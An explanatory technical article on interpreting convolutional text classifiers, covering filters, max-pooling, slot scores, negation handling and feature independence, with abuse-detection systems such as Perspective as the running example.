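# Explaining convolutional text classifiers, and whether their learned features are independent

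## What is a convolutional text classifier, and what is there to explain?

A convolutional text classifier is a neural network that assigns a text to a category, such as "abusive" or "harmless", by scoring its n-grams. An n-gram is a run of n neighbouring words, so "you idiot" is a 2-gram. The network typically has a few hundred filters (also called kernels), each a set of learned weights that scores every n-gram of one fixed length. The network keeps only each filter's highest score in the text, and a weighted sum of these scores decides the category. Researchers borrowed the design from image recognition, where the filters slide over pixels, and by 2015 it was a standard baseline for classifying sentences. They usually tested it on sentiment in reviews, and detecting hate speech on social media became one of its main applications.

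Because the last step is a sum, a simple way to explain a prediction is to find the n-grams that scored high and report how much each one added. This account would be fairly complete if every filter responded to one recognisable kind of phrase and the filters did separate jobs, but training guarantees neither condition.

### From words to a decision

Kim (2014), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*, described a version with a single layer of filters, and most later work builds on it.

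The network first replaces each word with a word vector, a list of 300 numbers. Kim took these vectors from word2vec, a program that had derived them from 100 billion words of Google News, giving similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. On single sentences from film reviews, accuracy was 76.1% when the vectors started out random, 81.0% when the word2vec vectors were kept fixed, and 81.5% when training could adjust them. Adjusting the vectors also changed which words were close together. The nearest neighbour of "bad" was "good" in word2vec, presumably because the two words fit the same sentences, but "terrible" after training on film reviews.

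The network then applies filters to the word vectors. A filter of width 3 has one weight for every number in three neighbouring word vectors, 900 in all. To score a 3-gram, the network multiplies each number by its weight and sums the products. Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, write this as the inner product ⟨u_i, f_j⟩, where u_i is the word vectors of the n-gram starting at position i and f_j is the weights of filter j. The sum splits exactly into one portion per word, and each portion is called the slot score for that word's position, or slot, in the n-gram. Kim used 100 filters of each of the widths 3, 4 and 5, which makes 300 filters and 360,000 filter weights.

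Max-pooling then keeps only the highest score from each filter. A sentence of 20 words contains eighteen 3-grams, seventeen 4-grams and sixteen 5-grams, so Kim's filters produce 5,100 scores for it, which max-pooling reduces to 300. This lets the network handle texts of any length, but it discards information about where in the text each highest-scoring n-gram appeared and how many times it occurred.

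Each filter also has a bias, a constant b_j that the network adds to the score, and a function called ReLU ("rectified linear unit") replaces any negative result with 0. What comes out is the filter's feature, p_j:

p_j = ReLU(b_j + max_i ⟨u_i, f_j⟩)

Kim adds the bias and applies ReLU at every position before taking the maximum. Taking the maximum first gives the same value, because neither operation can rank a lower score above a higher one. Jacovi and colleagues leave the bias out of their formula because it is identical for all n-grams and so cannot affect which of them a filter matches best. But it can affect whether the best match scores above zero, which matters in a small example below.

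The final step is the weighted sum, called the logit:

logit = Σ_j w_j p_j + c

Here w_j is the output weight of feature j and c is a constant. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−logit)) turns the logit into a probability, which is above one half when the logit is positive. With more than two categories, the network computes one such sum for each, and a function called softmax converts the sums into probabilities. With two categories, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the sums, so a single logit is enough.

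Training sets the filter weights, biases and output weights together from labelled examples, without anyone specifying which phrases each filter should respond to. Kim also used dropout, which sets a random half of the features to 0 at each training step so that the network cannot rely on particular combinations of them. Dropout encourages features that are useful individually, but it does not measure how individually useful the trained features are.

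On the film-review sentences, longer n-grams improved accuracy by less than four percentage points over single words. Zhang and Wallace (2015), in *A Sensitivity Analysis of (and Practitioners' Guide to) Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained networks with filters of only one width. Accuracy was 77.85% at width 1, which amounts to scoring words singly, 80.48% at width 3, and 81.65% at width 7, the best figure they list. It then fell slowly, to 80.91% at width 30. Zhang and Wallace also retrained a network with Kim's settings repeatedly on the same data, and its average accuracy ranged from 80.69% to 81.56%. Random starting weights and random dropout are enough to produce a somewhat different network each time. An explanation therefore applies to one particular set of trained weights, and a claim about what "the" filters for a dataset detect needs evidence from more than one training run.

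### A network small enough to check by hand

The toy network below has two filters and a table of scores for three words. Blanks and all other words score 0.

| Filter | Width | Bias | Slot scores | Output weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −3 | slot 1: "you" 2; slot 2: "idiot" 3, "fool" 3 | 2 |
| B | 1 | none | "idiot" 2, "fool" 2 | 1 |

The constant c is −2.5, so if A and B are the features of the two filters, the logit is 2A + B − 2.5. The classifier labels a text abusive if the logit is above 0.

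In the text "you idiot", filter A gives the only 2-gram the score 2 + 3 = 5, and the bias lowers it to 2, so A = 2. Filter B scores "you" 0 and "idiot" 2, so B is the higher score, 2. The logit is 2 × 2 + 2 − 2.5 = 3.5, which is a probability of about 97%, so the classifier labels the text abusive.

For "an idiot", filter A scores the 2-gram at 0 + 3 = 3. The bias cancels this, so A = 0. B is 2 as before. The logit is 0 + 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, which gives a probability of about 38%, so the text passes.

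The bias of −3 separates the two cases, because neither "you" nor "idiot" alone can lift filter A above 0. The two words must also be adjacent. "You are an idiot" contains the 2-grams "you are", "are an" and "an idiot", which score 2, 0 and 3. The highest score only cancels the bias, so the logit is again −0.5 and the classifier misses a plain insult. A filter of width 4 could detect it, which is one reason to use several widths.

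The toy example is tidier than anything training would produce. A real filter works on word vectors, so it gives every word in the vocabulary a score in every slot, and very few of those scores are exactly 0.

### Explaining the network and explaining a decision

Jacovi and colleagues distinguish between explaining a model and explaining a prediction, which people often confuse. A model explanation is a structured account of what the model has learned and holds for any text, while a prediction explanation describes how the model arrived at its output for a single text.

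A model-level explanation of the toy network might be that filter A activates only when "you" is directly followed by an insult, while filter B activates on any insult but never brings the logit above 0 on its own. Someone who knows this can predict the network's output for a new text and see why it misses "you are an idiot". Such explanations of real networks commonly start from the idea that filters act as n-gram detectors.

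A prediction-level explanation of "you idiot" can begin with the sum that produced its score of 3.5: feature A added 4, feature B added 2, and the constant subtracted 2.5. These contributions are unambiguous. But a person who wrote those words will want to know how much each word contributed, and the 3.5 is harder to divide between "you" and "idiot" than between A and B. "Idiot" feeds both filters, while "you" adds nothing by itself and 4 when "idiot" follows it. Any single number for "you" therefore depends on how we count a contribution that it makes only in combination with "idiot".

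Having the weights is not enough to give either kind of explanation. Kim's network has 360,000 weights in its filters alone, and if training also adjusts the word vectors, the 18,765 different words in the film-review data add more than five million. A complete list of these numbers would describe the network accurately, but it would be too long for anyone to use.

### Why people want reasons from an abuse classifier

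Abusive-language detection is the task of deciding automatically whether a text is abusive, and sometimes in what way or against whom. *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (Kiritchenko, Nejadgholi and Fraser, 2020) uses "abusive language" broadly, for any language that could offend, demean or marginalise another person, from profanity to severe threats. Definitions vary a good deal between researchers, and some messages that count as hate speech in one widely used dataset would not meet the definition behind another.

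A moderation classifier can do harm by missing a threat, which then stays up, or by wrongly flagging a post, which silences someone. Kiritchenko and colleagues describe a case from autumn 2020 in which Facebook's moderation system removed seemingly innocuous advertisements by small businesses. The owners lost revenue, and because they did not know why the advertisements had been removed, they did not know how to prevent it from happening again. An explanation would also have given them something to appeal against. Developers want explanations so they can find out whether a classifier relies on the wrong words, so an account of the whole model is more useful to them than a reason for any one removal.

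Human moderators review flagged posts and decide which flags to trust. Dhara and Sheth (2026) observe in *Beyond Accuracy* that moderators and users often cannot follow the logic behind a prediction. This matters because many flags can be wrong even when a model's accuracy is high. They trained RoBERTa, a large pretrained language model, on reader comments from news sites and got 94% accuracy. Yet more than a third of the test comments it flagged as toxic (118 of 314) were not toxic according to the human labels. Accuracy was still high because most comments are harmless and easy to classify correctly.

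Kiritchenko and colleagues note that older systems built on word lists and hand-chosen features were interpretable to some extent, but often much less accurate than neural networks, which they call "effectively black boxes". The one-layer convolutional network doesn't fit this division well, because every step in it can be inspected and is simple enough for a school exercise. It is hard to understand because of the number of steps and the way the filters share words.

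People still want reasons for automated moderation decisions, even though newer systems have replaced the ones that first prompted this demand. York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, recall that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, called early in the Covid-19 pandemic for automated moderation to be highly transparent. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, announced research into how platforms can use large language models for moderation while respecting free expression.

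### Convolutional networks in abuse detection since 2017

In spring 2017 the German government was threatening social networks with fines of up to 50 million euros for leaving hateful posts online. That summer Gambäck and Sikdar (2017), in *Using Convolutional Neural Networks to Classify Hate-Speech*, presented a convolutional network that sorted tweets into racism, sexism, both or neither. Their best version used word2vec vectors and reached an F-score of 78.3%, against 73.9% for an earlier logistic regression on runs of four characters. The F-score combines precision (the share of flags that are right) with recall (the share of abusive texts found). The gain came entirely from precision, which rose from 73% to 86%, while recall fell from 78% to 72%.

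The dataset was also small. Of its 6,655 tweets, 946 were labelled sexism, 91 racism and 18 both. The published error counts for the ten test rounds add up to 30 racist tweets recognised as racist and 61 classified as harmless. The experiment showed that such a network could compete on the task and was cautious about flagging tweets, but it provides very little evidence of how well filters detect racism.

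Recurrent networks, which process a text word by word, soon followed. So did hybrids such as the CNN-GRU classifier, which feeds the output of convolutional filters into a recurrent layer. From 2018, pretrained transformers became the dominant approach, and BERT is the best known of the early ones. In these large networks, the vector for each word depends on the other words in the text.

The most widely used convolutional abuse detector was probably the one inside Perspective, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. A client sent a short text and got back a toxicity score between 0 and 1. At its peak Perspective handled 500 million requests a day, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), and the *New York Times* built it into its comment system. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a study of toxic output from language models, describes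 the score as the output of a convolutional network trained on comments from Wikipedia and news sites. *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus* (2022) describes a multilingual BERT model distilled into a convolutional network for a single language. Distillation means training a small network, which costs less to run, to reproduce the scores of a large one.

Jigsaw's own researchers examined what the copying loses in *Lost in Distillation* (Chvasta, Lees and colleagues, 2022). They trained a network much like Kim's, with 300 filters at each width from 2 to 6, on 28 million comments that a BERT model had scored. The small network matched the BERT model on the usual test set of news comments. But on HateCheck, a collection of short texts written to probe specific weaknesses, its AUC was only 0.664, against 0.831 for the BERT model. (AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random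 abusive text above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing.) The gap was widest on harmless sentences that negate a hateful phrase, words with swapped letters, and implied derogation. A convolutional network trained without distillation also did badly on HateCheck, so the weakness probably comes at least as much from the architecture as from the distillation. Classifiers with the same score on a standard test set can evidently work quite differently, which is one of the best practical arguments for examining how they work.

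By then Jigsaw had already begun using a transformer that works directly on bytes. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) reports that the service used it to add ten languages in December 2021, after convolutional and BERT-type candidates had proved too inaccurate, too biased or too slow for them. The languages already on offer kept their existing models, which Jigsaw planned to replace later. Jigsaw also retrained models without publishing version numbers, as Hartmann and colleagues complain, so researchers often cannot tell which model produced an old score.

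Perspective is in its last weeks. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the final day of service and offers no direct help with migration. Jigsaw says it is closing the service because AI capabilities have evolved and demand for a standalone tool has fallen. Large platforms have turned to large language models. Help Net Security's *Google study finds LLMs are embedded at every stage of abuse detection* (2026) summarises a survey that found them used to label training data, detect abuse, review appeals and audit the results. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which relays reporting by the *Financial Times*, says Meta gave about half of its human moderation requests to such models in 2025 and plans to pass 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. Meta says its models make 13% fewer errors than people, but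 one insider says they still remove harmless posts.

Dhara and Sheth call pretrained transformers the most popular method in research. Convolutional layers still appear occasionally. For example, *Not-in-Perspective* (2026), which deals with negations that fool toxicity detectors, tests three models, one of which combines a recurrent and a convolutional network.

Nobody would choose Kim's network to moderate a large new platform today. It is now useful mainly for studying explanations, because its calculations are simple enough to follow. Each logit is a weighted sum of features, and each feature above zero comes from the n-gram that scored highest on its filter. Anyone who has the weights can trace the calculation from the words to the classification, and compare it with what a word-highlighting method reports. Nobody can do this by hand for BERT, which has more than 100 million parameters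 in 12 layers and is small by present standards.

The need to hold the weights is a serious limitation. Hartmann and colleagues surveyed 241 papers that use or study Perspective and found disparities that researchers could measure but not explain, such as its over-flagging of African-American English. The service was known to have used a convolutional network, but its training data and the records of who had labelled them were largely closed to outsiders. Without those, nobody could establish whether the annotators, their instructions or the choice of texts caused the disparities. Even full access to the weights would only have shown which words and phrases raised the score. Findings about a one-layer network also need fresh testing before anyone applies them to a transformer, where the vector for "idiot" already contains information from the rest of the sentence by the time the classifier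 computes a score.

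## What does a single filter respond to?

The usual answer is that each filter detects one family of similar n-grams. A filter might give high scores to "had no issues", "had zero issues" and "had no problems", and low scores to everything else. If so, a list of its highest-scoring n-grams would describe the filter well enough.

Early inspections seemed to support this. Kalchbrenner, Grefenstette and Blunsom (2014), in *A Convolutional Neural Network for Modelling Sentences*, trained a deeper convolutional network on film-review sentences and ranked every 7-gram in the validation and test data by its score on each of 288 first-layer detectors. They printed the top five 7-grams for four of the detectors. One list consists of praise and another of negative phrases. Every 7-gram in the third contains "not" or "n't", and every one in the fourth contains "too". But the top five show only what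 a detector responds to most strongly, and even they need some interpretation. The "not" list includes both "n't have any huge laughs in its" and "n't stop me from enjoying much of", so that detector responded to negation whether or not the reviewer liked the film.

Jacovi and colleagues examined responses below the most extreme ones. They trained one-layer networks on three sets of reviews, each half positive and half negative: about 10,000 sentences from film reviews, 225,000 Amazon reviews of electronics, and 598,000 Yelp reviews of businesses. The networks were small, with 10 or 50 filters of widths 2, 3 and 4 and 50 numbers per word vector. Kim had used 300 filters and 300 numbers per word vector.

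### N-grams that win by default

Max-pooling passes on each filter's highest score, even when nothing in the text matches the filter well. Jacovi and colleagues illustrate this with a ten-filter network and a favourable review of a product that "fits perfectly" and "offers good protection". Six of the ten filters count towards the negative class, but each still has a best match, which is "good protection" for one and "fits perfectly" for another. An explanation that listed every pooled n-gram would present these as evidence of a bad review. Jacovi and colleagues call such n-grams accidental, and call an n-gram deliberate if it got through because the filter does score it highly.

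To separate the two, they look for a threshold for each filter. They start by giving filter j a class identity, c_j = argmax_k W_kj, which is the class k to which the filter has its largest output weight. Then they run the trained network on many texts and record the feature p_j and the predicted class for each. At any candidate threshold t, the filter's purity is

purity(j, t) = (number of texts with p_j ≥ t that the network assigns to c_j) / (number of texts with p_j ≥ t)

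Suppose a filter with a positive identity reaches at least 2 on 400 texts, and the network calls 300 of them positive. Its purity at t = 2 is then 300/400 = 0.75. At t = 0 every text counts, so purity is the share of all texts that the network assigns to the class, which should be about one half on these balanced datasets. The filter's threshold is the lowest t that reaches a chosen purity, and Jacovi and colleagues found that a purity of 0.75 worked well.

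They tested the thresholds by replacing ReLU with a function that keeps a value if it reaches the filter's threshold and otherwise sets it to 0. On the film reviews, at purity 0.75, this removed about 44% of the pooled values, and accuracy rose slightly. Results on the electronics reviews were similar. For one filter, the lowest threshold that met the purity requirement removed 99.99% of the values, so the network had in effect lost a whole filter and performed no worse.

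This is good evidence that the network can get the labels right without many of its pooled n-grams, but weaker evidence for the paper's stronger claim that values below the threshold contribute nothing to the prediction. In the original network, every positive value contributes to the logit. The low values may be similar across texts, with positive and negative filters roughly cancelling, so removing them all would change little. Some predictions must also have changed, since accuracy changed. The paper does not report fidelity, meaning how often the two versions give the same answer, and it describes no control such as dropping 44% of the values at random.

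Another problem is that purity measures agreement with the network's final prediction, which all the filters produce together. A filter with a tiny output weight can have high purity just because the n-grams that activate it most strongly appear in texts that other filters already classify. Class identity can also rest on a tiny difference in weights. With two classes, only the difference between a filter's two output weights affects the result, yet a filter with weights of 0.51 and 0.50 is assigned a class in the same way as one with 2 and −2. Jacovi and colleagues note that the more filters a network has, the less any one of them correlates with the decision, so reaching the same purity means discarding more n-grams. The 44% figure therefore applies to their small film-review network, and a network with 300 filters, like Kim's, could give a very different one.

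### Dividing a score among the words

Slot scores show which words a filter's score came from. The table gives them for a filter of width 3 from the electronics network. The first four rows show n-grams from real reviews that are among the filter's top seven. Jacovi and colleagues found the words in the last row by picking the highest-scoring word for each slot separately.

| N-gram | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Score |
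|---|---|---|---|---|
| still working perfect | 1.58 | 1.22 | 3.62 | 6.42 |
| isolation proves invaluable | 0.39 | 1.03 | 4.19 | 5.61 |
| works as good | 1.91 | 1.45 | 2.08 | 5.44 |
| still holding strong | 1.58 | 1.81 | 1.98 | 5.37 |
| saves delight invaluable | 2.52 | 2.29 | 4.19 | 9.00 |

"Isolation proves invaluable" gets three quarters of its score from its last word, while "still holding strong" gets about a third from each word. Neither scores close to 9.00. Averaged over all the filters in this network, the best n-gram that occurs in the reviews scores 30% less than the best n-gram possible with the vocabulary, and real n-grams almost never have the top word in every slot.

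One reason is that training adjusts the filters only on n-grams that occur. The word "crt" (a type of screen) scores 2.10 in slot 1 of this filter, more than "works" at 1.91. If "crt" rarely comes just before other high-scoring words, max-pooling rarely selects it, and training doesn't correct its score. Jacovi and colleagues call such a score essentially random. Listing the best words for each slot is therefore a poor way to find out what a filter does on real text. Jacovi and colleagues also mention, but did not test, an attack that exploits the gap, in which a few strings of odd words could push filters far beyond their usual range and so change the classification.

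They proposed two other explanations for the unfilled slots. One filter might respond to several families of n-grams, each relying on different slots, or a slot might mainly serve to exclude n-grams with certain words in that position.

### Two families in one filter

To look for several families of n-grams, they grouped the n-grams above a filter's threshold by their slot scores. They used Mean Shift, a clustering method that looks for dense regions and does not require the number of groups to be set in advance.

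The n-grams for one positive filter in the Yelp network form two clusters. The larger, with 83% of the n-grams, contains phrases such as "was super intriguing" and "am so grateful". Its average slot scores rise towards the last word, from 0.75 to 1.97 to 2.79. The smaller, with the other 17%, contains phrases such as "go wrong when" and "go wrong pairing", with averages of 2.87, 2.17 and 0.12. These averages total 5.51 for the larger cluster and 5.16 for the smaller. Max-pooling passes on only the total score, so the rest of the network cannot use this filter's output to distinguish the two kinds of phrase.

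The filter counts "go wrong" as praise because on Yelp the phrase nearly always follows "can't" or "won't". It has learned this association even when the negation falls outside its three-word window. A complaint that things "go wrong when" the restaurant is busy would therefore score 7.69 on this positive filter. A reader of its top n-grams would have to know the data well to understand why "go wrong" was there.

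Mixed filters are less surprising given that a filter reduces each 3-gram, a list of 150 numbers in these networks, to a single score, and very different n-grams can get the same score. In *SHAP values for Explaining CNN-based Text Classification Models*, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2020) argue that a filter should capture one specific meaning, because words with similar meanings have similar vectors and so get similar scores. That reason is correct, but it doesn't show that n-grams with similar scores have similar meanings. Zhao and colleagues say that practice also differs from this ideal because several filters often select the same n-gram. Their network had 150 filters, and it may be that filters in small networks have to detect several patterns each, while larger networks have more filters than they need. Neither paper tests this.

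It is hard to say how common mixed filters are. Jacovi and colleagues write that filters often detect several distinct families, but they show the clustering in detail for only one filter. They do not count the filters that split, or check whether the same families reappear when they retrain the network. The number of clusters that Mean Shift finds also depends on how wide a neighbourhood it uses.

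### Words that lower a score

The idea that some slots keep words out has more examples behind it. Jacovi and colleagues took the top n-grams of a filter and searched for near-copies, differing in one word, that fell below the threshold. These are some of the results for a positive filter in the electronics network:

| N-gram | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is surprisingly good | 2.30 | 4.32 | 2.80 | 9.42 |
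| is probably good | 2.30 | −1.66 | 2.80 | 3.44 |
| is only good | 2.30 | −2.82 | 2.80 | 2.28 |
| is not good | 2.30 | −3.40 | 2.80 | 1.70 |
| not very satisfied | −2.60 | 2.17 | 5.09 | 4.66 |

Some near-copies score low because a good word is missing, but the more interesting ones contain a word that lowers the score. To find these, Jacovi and colleagues recompute the score without the negative slot and check whether the n-gram would then pass the threshold. For example, the score of "not very satisfied" would rise from 4.66 to 7.26.

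This only keeps one n-gram from scoring high. If a reviewer writes that the screen "is not good" but the sound "is surprisingly good", max-pooling takes the second phrase, and the filter's feature is as high as if the first were absent. In a review with no praise, the filter's low score means only that it adds little or nothing to the positive side, and some other filter has to supply the evidence that the review is negative. And in "not what I would call very good", "not" and "good" are too far apart for this filter to score them together.

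Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable Text Classification Using CNN and Max-pooling*, say that Jacovi and colleagues do not connect the input words to the n-gram features. That seems mistaken, since slot scores connect the two. Their own method also starts from slot scores but divides each by the n-gram's total, so the words' shares add up to 1. The shares are easy to read when all the slot scores are positive. For "is not good", the method would give "is" 135%, "not" −200% and "good" 165%. These shares are arithmetically correct but harder to understand than the original scores.

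### Negation and intensifiers

In the filter above, "not" in slot 2 lowers the score by 3.40 points whatever the next word is. This is correct before "good", where it removes a false sign of praise. Before "bad", "not" should raise the score, but one set of slot scores cannot do both. Intensifiers, the words that strengthen an adjective, also get a fixed score, but this does less harm. "Very" adds 2.17 in slot 2, which helps "am very satisfied" (9.26) pass the threshold. "Am very disappointed" gets the same bonus but reaches only 2.30, because "disappointed" has a negative score. A negative filter can have its own bonus for "very", so the two filters together can handle both cases.

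A positive filter could detect "not bad" by requiring both words, just as filter A in the toy network detects "you idiot". Studies differ on whether training produces such filters.

Sun, Li and Lu (2023), in *Unraveling Feature Extraction Mechanisms in Neural Networks*, use the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical description of how very wide networks change during training. They derive that, under suitable starting weights, a convolutional network's score for an n-gram grows mainly as a sum over its words, each driven by how often the word occurs in positive and in negative training texts. They then trained a real network, 64 units wide, on film-review sentences and labelled phrases from them. "Not" occurred in 2,086 negative examples and 813 positive ones, so it acquired a negative score. Adding it before a positive adjective correctly made the phrase less positive, but adding it before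 a negative adjective made the phrase more negative.

One of Sun and colleagues' models multiplies the representations of neighbouring words, while their other models add them. The multiplying model did much better on negated negative adjectives. It was also more accurate than the convolutional network on the data with labelled phrases (81.3% against 79.2%). But it was less accurate when trained on whole sentences alone (77.8% against 81.0%), so being able to reverse a word's meaning did not make it the better classifier overall.

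Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, reached a more favourable view with a network closer to Kim's. It had 256 filters of widths 3 to 6, max-pooling, and an extra layer of ten units before the output. They measured a filter's importance by its conductance, which is how much of the change in prediction between an empty input and the actual sentence passes through that filter. On about 4,000 film-review sentences, almost every filter pushed consistently towards one sentiment. This would be unsurprising without the extra layer, because each feature would have a fixed output weight and could not be negative, but the extra layer could have let filters push in both directions.

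Dhamdhere and colleagues found three filters that responded to "not good" in the sentence "this is not good", then looked at the other sentences in which those filters mattered. Some contained negation, some only faint praise such as "mildly amusing", and a few were errors. The filters for "not bad" gave cleaner results, including "it's never boring" and "is never lethargic". They conclude that the network understands negation and has filters dedicated to it.

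The sentences are suggestive but not conclusive, because a filter that had simply learned to give "never" a high score would also pick out "never boring". Ruling this out would require comparing the filter's scores for "never boring", "never exciting" and "boring" alone. Sun and colleagues made a similar comparison, but their network adds up the scores of all its n-grams, while Kim's keeps only the highest. Summing gives a single word like "not" more chances to contribute, so both findings could be right about their own networks. The adjective test is still missing for a network with max-pooling and filters wide enough to cover the negated phrase.

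Koupaee and Wang (2018), in *Analyzing and Interpreting Convolutional Neural Networks in NLP*, also report that a sentiment network captures negation and intensity, based on heat maps of how filter values change when a word such as "not" appears. Their filters have width 1, though, so no filter covers both "not" and the word it negates. With such filters, max-pooling ignores word order, and adding a word can only raise a feature or leave it unchanged. The heat maps can show that "not" activates some filters, but "not" produces the same values whether it negates "good" or "bad". Their list of errors fits this reading. The network labeled both "It isn't great." and "Isn't it great?" negative, and only the first label was correct. It also misclassified a sentence saying that "no number of fantastic sets" could hide a film's emptiness, and it labeled "a resonant tale of racism, revenge and retribution"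 negative because of the film's subject.

Networks that combine words in other ways seem to treat negation differently. *Molding CNNs for text* (2015) replaces the additive filter with products of word vectors and includes n-grams whose words are not adjacent. In its examples, the network handles both negation and double negation. In the recurrent networks examined in *Implicit N-grams Induced by Recurrence* (2022), "not" tended to weaken both positive and negative adjectives, and "very" tended to strengthen both. The additive filter is therefore the likely source of the difficulty with "not bad", although these networks also differ from Kim's in other ways.

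### Word order inside a filter

Because each slot has its own weights, a filter can give "not very" and "very not" different scores. Marzban and Crick (2021), in *Interpreting Convolutional Networks Trained on Textual Data*, tested how much a network depends on this sensitivity to word order. They used 50,000 film reviews and a network with two convolutional layers, the first with 32 filters of five slots each. After training, they copied the first layer into a new network, shuffled its slots, froze it, and trained the remaining layers from scratch.

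| First layer | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| As trained | 83.19% |
| Slots shuffled within each filter | 81.37% |
| Slots shuffled across all filters | 78.45% |
| Random weights | 67.93% |

Putting the slots of each filter in the wrong order lowered performance by less than two points. Even mixing slots from different filters lowered it by less than five, while using random weights lowered it by 15. So most of the first layer's contribution came from which words the individual slots score high or low, with rather little from how the slots fit together into phrases.

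The experiment probably understates the importance of word order. Marzban and Crick removed stop words, which are very common words, before training. Standard stop-word lists include "not" and "very", whose positions matter most for sentiment. The later layers could also adapt to the shuffled filters during retraining. Still, the result agrees with the small gain Zhang and Wallace got from longer n-grams on film-review sentences.

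Marzban and Crick then ranked words by importance, multiplying each number in a word's vector by the matching filter weight and adding up the absolute values of the products over all slots and filters. The ranking clearly finds useful words. A network trained on only the top 5% of words, 1,169 of them, reached 84.42%, against 85.33% with the full vocabulary and 64.29% with a random 5%. These figures are higher because the networks could adjust their word vectors. The ranking is still crude, because it takes absolute values before adding, so a word can rank high even if its positive and negative products cancel and its slot scores are near zero.

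Marzban and Crick tried to read the filters more directly, by clustering the 160 slots together with the word vectors. This failed because all 160 fell in the most crowded cluster, which held 85% of the vocabulary when they used five clusters. We would therefore learn little about what a filter responds to by looking up the words closest to its weights, and its scores on actual n-grams are a better guide.

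### Checking filters against a known answer

In all these studies, a person looks at n-grams and decides what they have in common, and for sentiment there is no list of right answers to check that judgment against. *Discovering influential text using convolutional neural networks* (Ayers, Sanford and colleagues, 2024) studies a case where such a list exists. It builds on the work of Jacovi and colleagues but does not repeat the threshold experiment. The data were 28,386 posts about Covid from the Chinese platform Weibo, and the network had to predict which ones a content-review service run by Baidu would flag with certainty. The service does this only when a post contains a phrase on its blacklist, and it reports the phrase.

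The network was 87% accurate, and its filters pointed to five of the most common blacklisted phrases. A logistic regression on n-grams found three of the five, and a topic model matched none of them clearly. So filters can recover real causes of a decision, at least when those causes are fixed phrases.

The filters did not always match the blacklisted phrases exactly. The top n-grams of the most heavily weighted filter all name the Wuhan Institute of Virology, while the blacklisted phrase is "Wuhan virus". The institute's Chinese name contains those words, so the filter had found the right posts, but someone without the blacklist might well have concluded that the censor was protecting the institute. Ayers and colleagues match another filter to "provincial party secretary". Two of its top three n-grams are about party secretaries, and the third is about a statement by a named person at an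 institute. This may be another mixed filter, but the word vectors came from a BERT-type model and carried information from the rest of the post, so the n-gram is only part of what the filter responded to.

Ayers and colleagues also had to set aside filters whose values hardly varied from one text to another, much like the filter that lost 99.99% of its values in 2018. For a second dataset, of complaints to an American consumer-protection agency, they had no list to check their filter labels against. One label was "payday loans", and all of that filter's top n-grams contain the phrase. Another was "reference to previous interactions", for a filter whose top n-grams include "police department like they were" and have little obvious in common. The network's accuracy on these complaints was 76%. Three quarters of the complaints in the sample had received a timely response, so always predicting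 a timely response would have been about as accurate if the test set had the same mix. These labels are best treated as suggestions for experiments, as Ayers and colleagues also recommend.

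## What would it mean for learned features to be independent?

Filters that respond to several kinds of phrase can easily overlap. If two of them both respond to "idiot", an explanation that lists their contributions separately may count one word as two pieces of evidence. Whether features are "independent" is harder to say, because the word covers at least four different claims:

- Features are statistically independent if the value of one in a text tells us nothing about the value of the other.
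- Filters are geometrically independent, or orthogonal, if the inner product of their weights is zero.
- Features are additive if their joint effect on the output equals the sum of their separate effects.
- Features are distinct in meaning if no two of them detect the same thing.

Statistical independence depends on the texts as well as the network. Orthogonality depends only on the filter weights, and additivity only on what the network does after pooling. Whether filters differ in meaning depends on someone's judgement of what each filter's n-grams have in common. So there is little reason to expect features that are independent in one of these four senses to be independent in the others.

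### Features that vary together

The toy network from the first section has two filters. A needs "you" directly followed by an insult, and B needs only an insult. These are their features and the logit, 2A + B − 2.5, on four texts:

| Text | A | B | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| you idiot | 2 | 2 | 3.5 |
| an idiot | 0 | 2 | −0.5 |
| you rock | 0 | 0 | −2.5 |
| nice day | 0 | 0 | −2.5 |

If the four texts are equally common, A has a mean of 0.5 and B a mean of 1. Their covariance, the average product of their deviations from these means, is 0.5. Dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations, 0.87 and 1, gives a correlation of about 0.58.

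The figure depends on the texts, and without "an idiot" it would be 1. But A and B cannot be independent on any collection of texts in which both vary, because A is above zero only if the text contains an insult, and then B is above zero too.

Correlation measures only straight-line relationships, so a correlation of zero would not prove independence either. If one feature takes the values 0, 1 and 2 on three texts and another takes 1, 0 and 1, their correlation is zero, even though the first value determines the second. In *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) trained networks that add up one learned curve per input, with a penalty on correlation between the curves. A stronger penalty made the curves less correlated, but they still depended on each other non-linearly.

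Features can be fully statistically independent without being distinct. Suppose filter C gives a score of 1 only to "idiot" and "fool", filter D gives 1 only to "idiot" and "thanks", and the texts are the single words "idiot", "fool", "thanks" and "hello", all equally common. Each filter is 1 on half the texts and both are 1 on a quarter, as independence requires, yet both detect "idiot". The filters are not orthogonal either, because if each word has its own coordinate, the cosine of the angle between their weights is 0.5 rather than 0.

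### Filters at right angles

Orthogonality is attractive because anyone with the weights can check it without running any text through the network. It matters most in research on larger networks, where researchers often treat a layer's activity as a sum of directions, one for each property of the input. If the directions are orthogonal, one can read each property without interference from the others. Orthogonality guarantees much less in a convolutional text classifier, because the network slides its filters along the text and keeps only each filter's highest score.

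Suppose two insult detectors have width 2. The first has its weights for "idiot" and "fool" in slot 1 and zeros in slot 2, and the second has the same weights in slot 2 and zeros in slot 1. The filters are orthogonal because every term in their inner product is zero. But if the text has a blank at each end, both filters score every word and get the same highest score. Their features are equal in every text, so they correlate perfectly and have the same meaning.

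Belmekki, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Map Similarity Reduction in Convolutional Neural Networks*, prove the general point for networks that process images. A feature map is the full list of a filter's scores before pooling. For a one-dimensional input, the inner product of two feature maps F_1 and F_2 is

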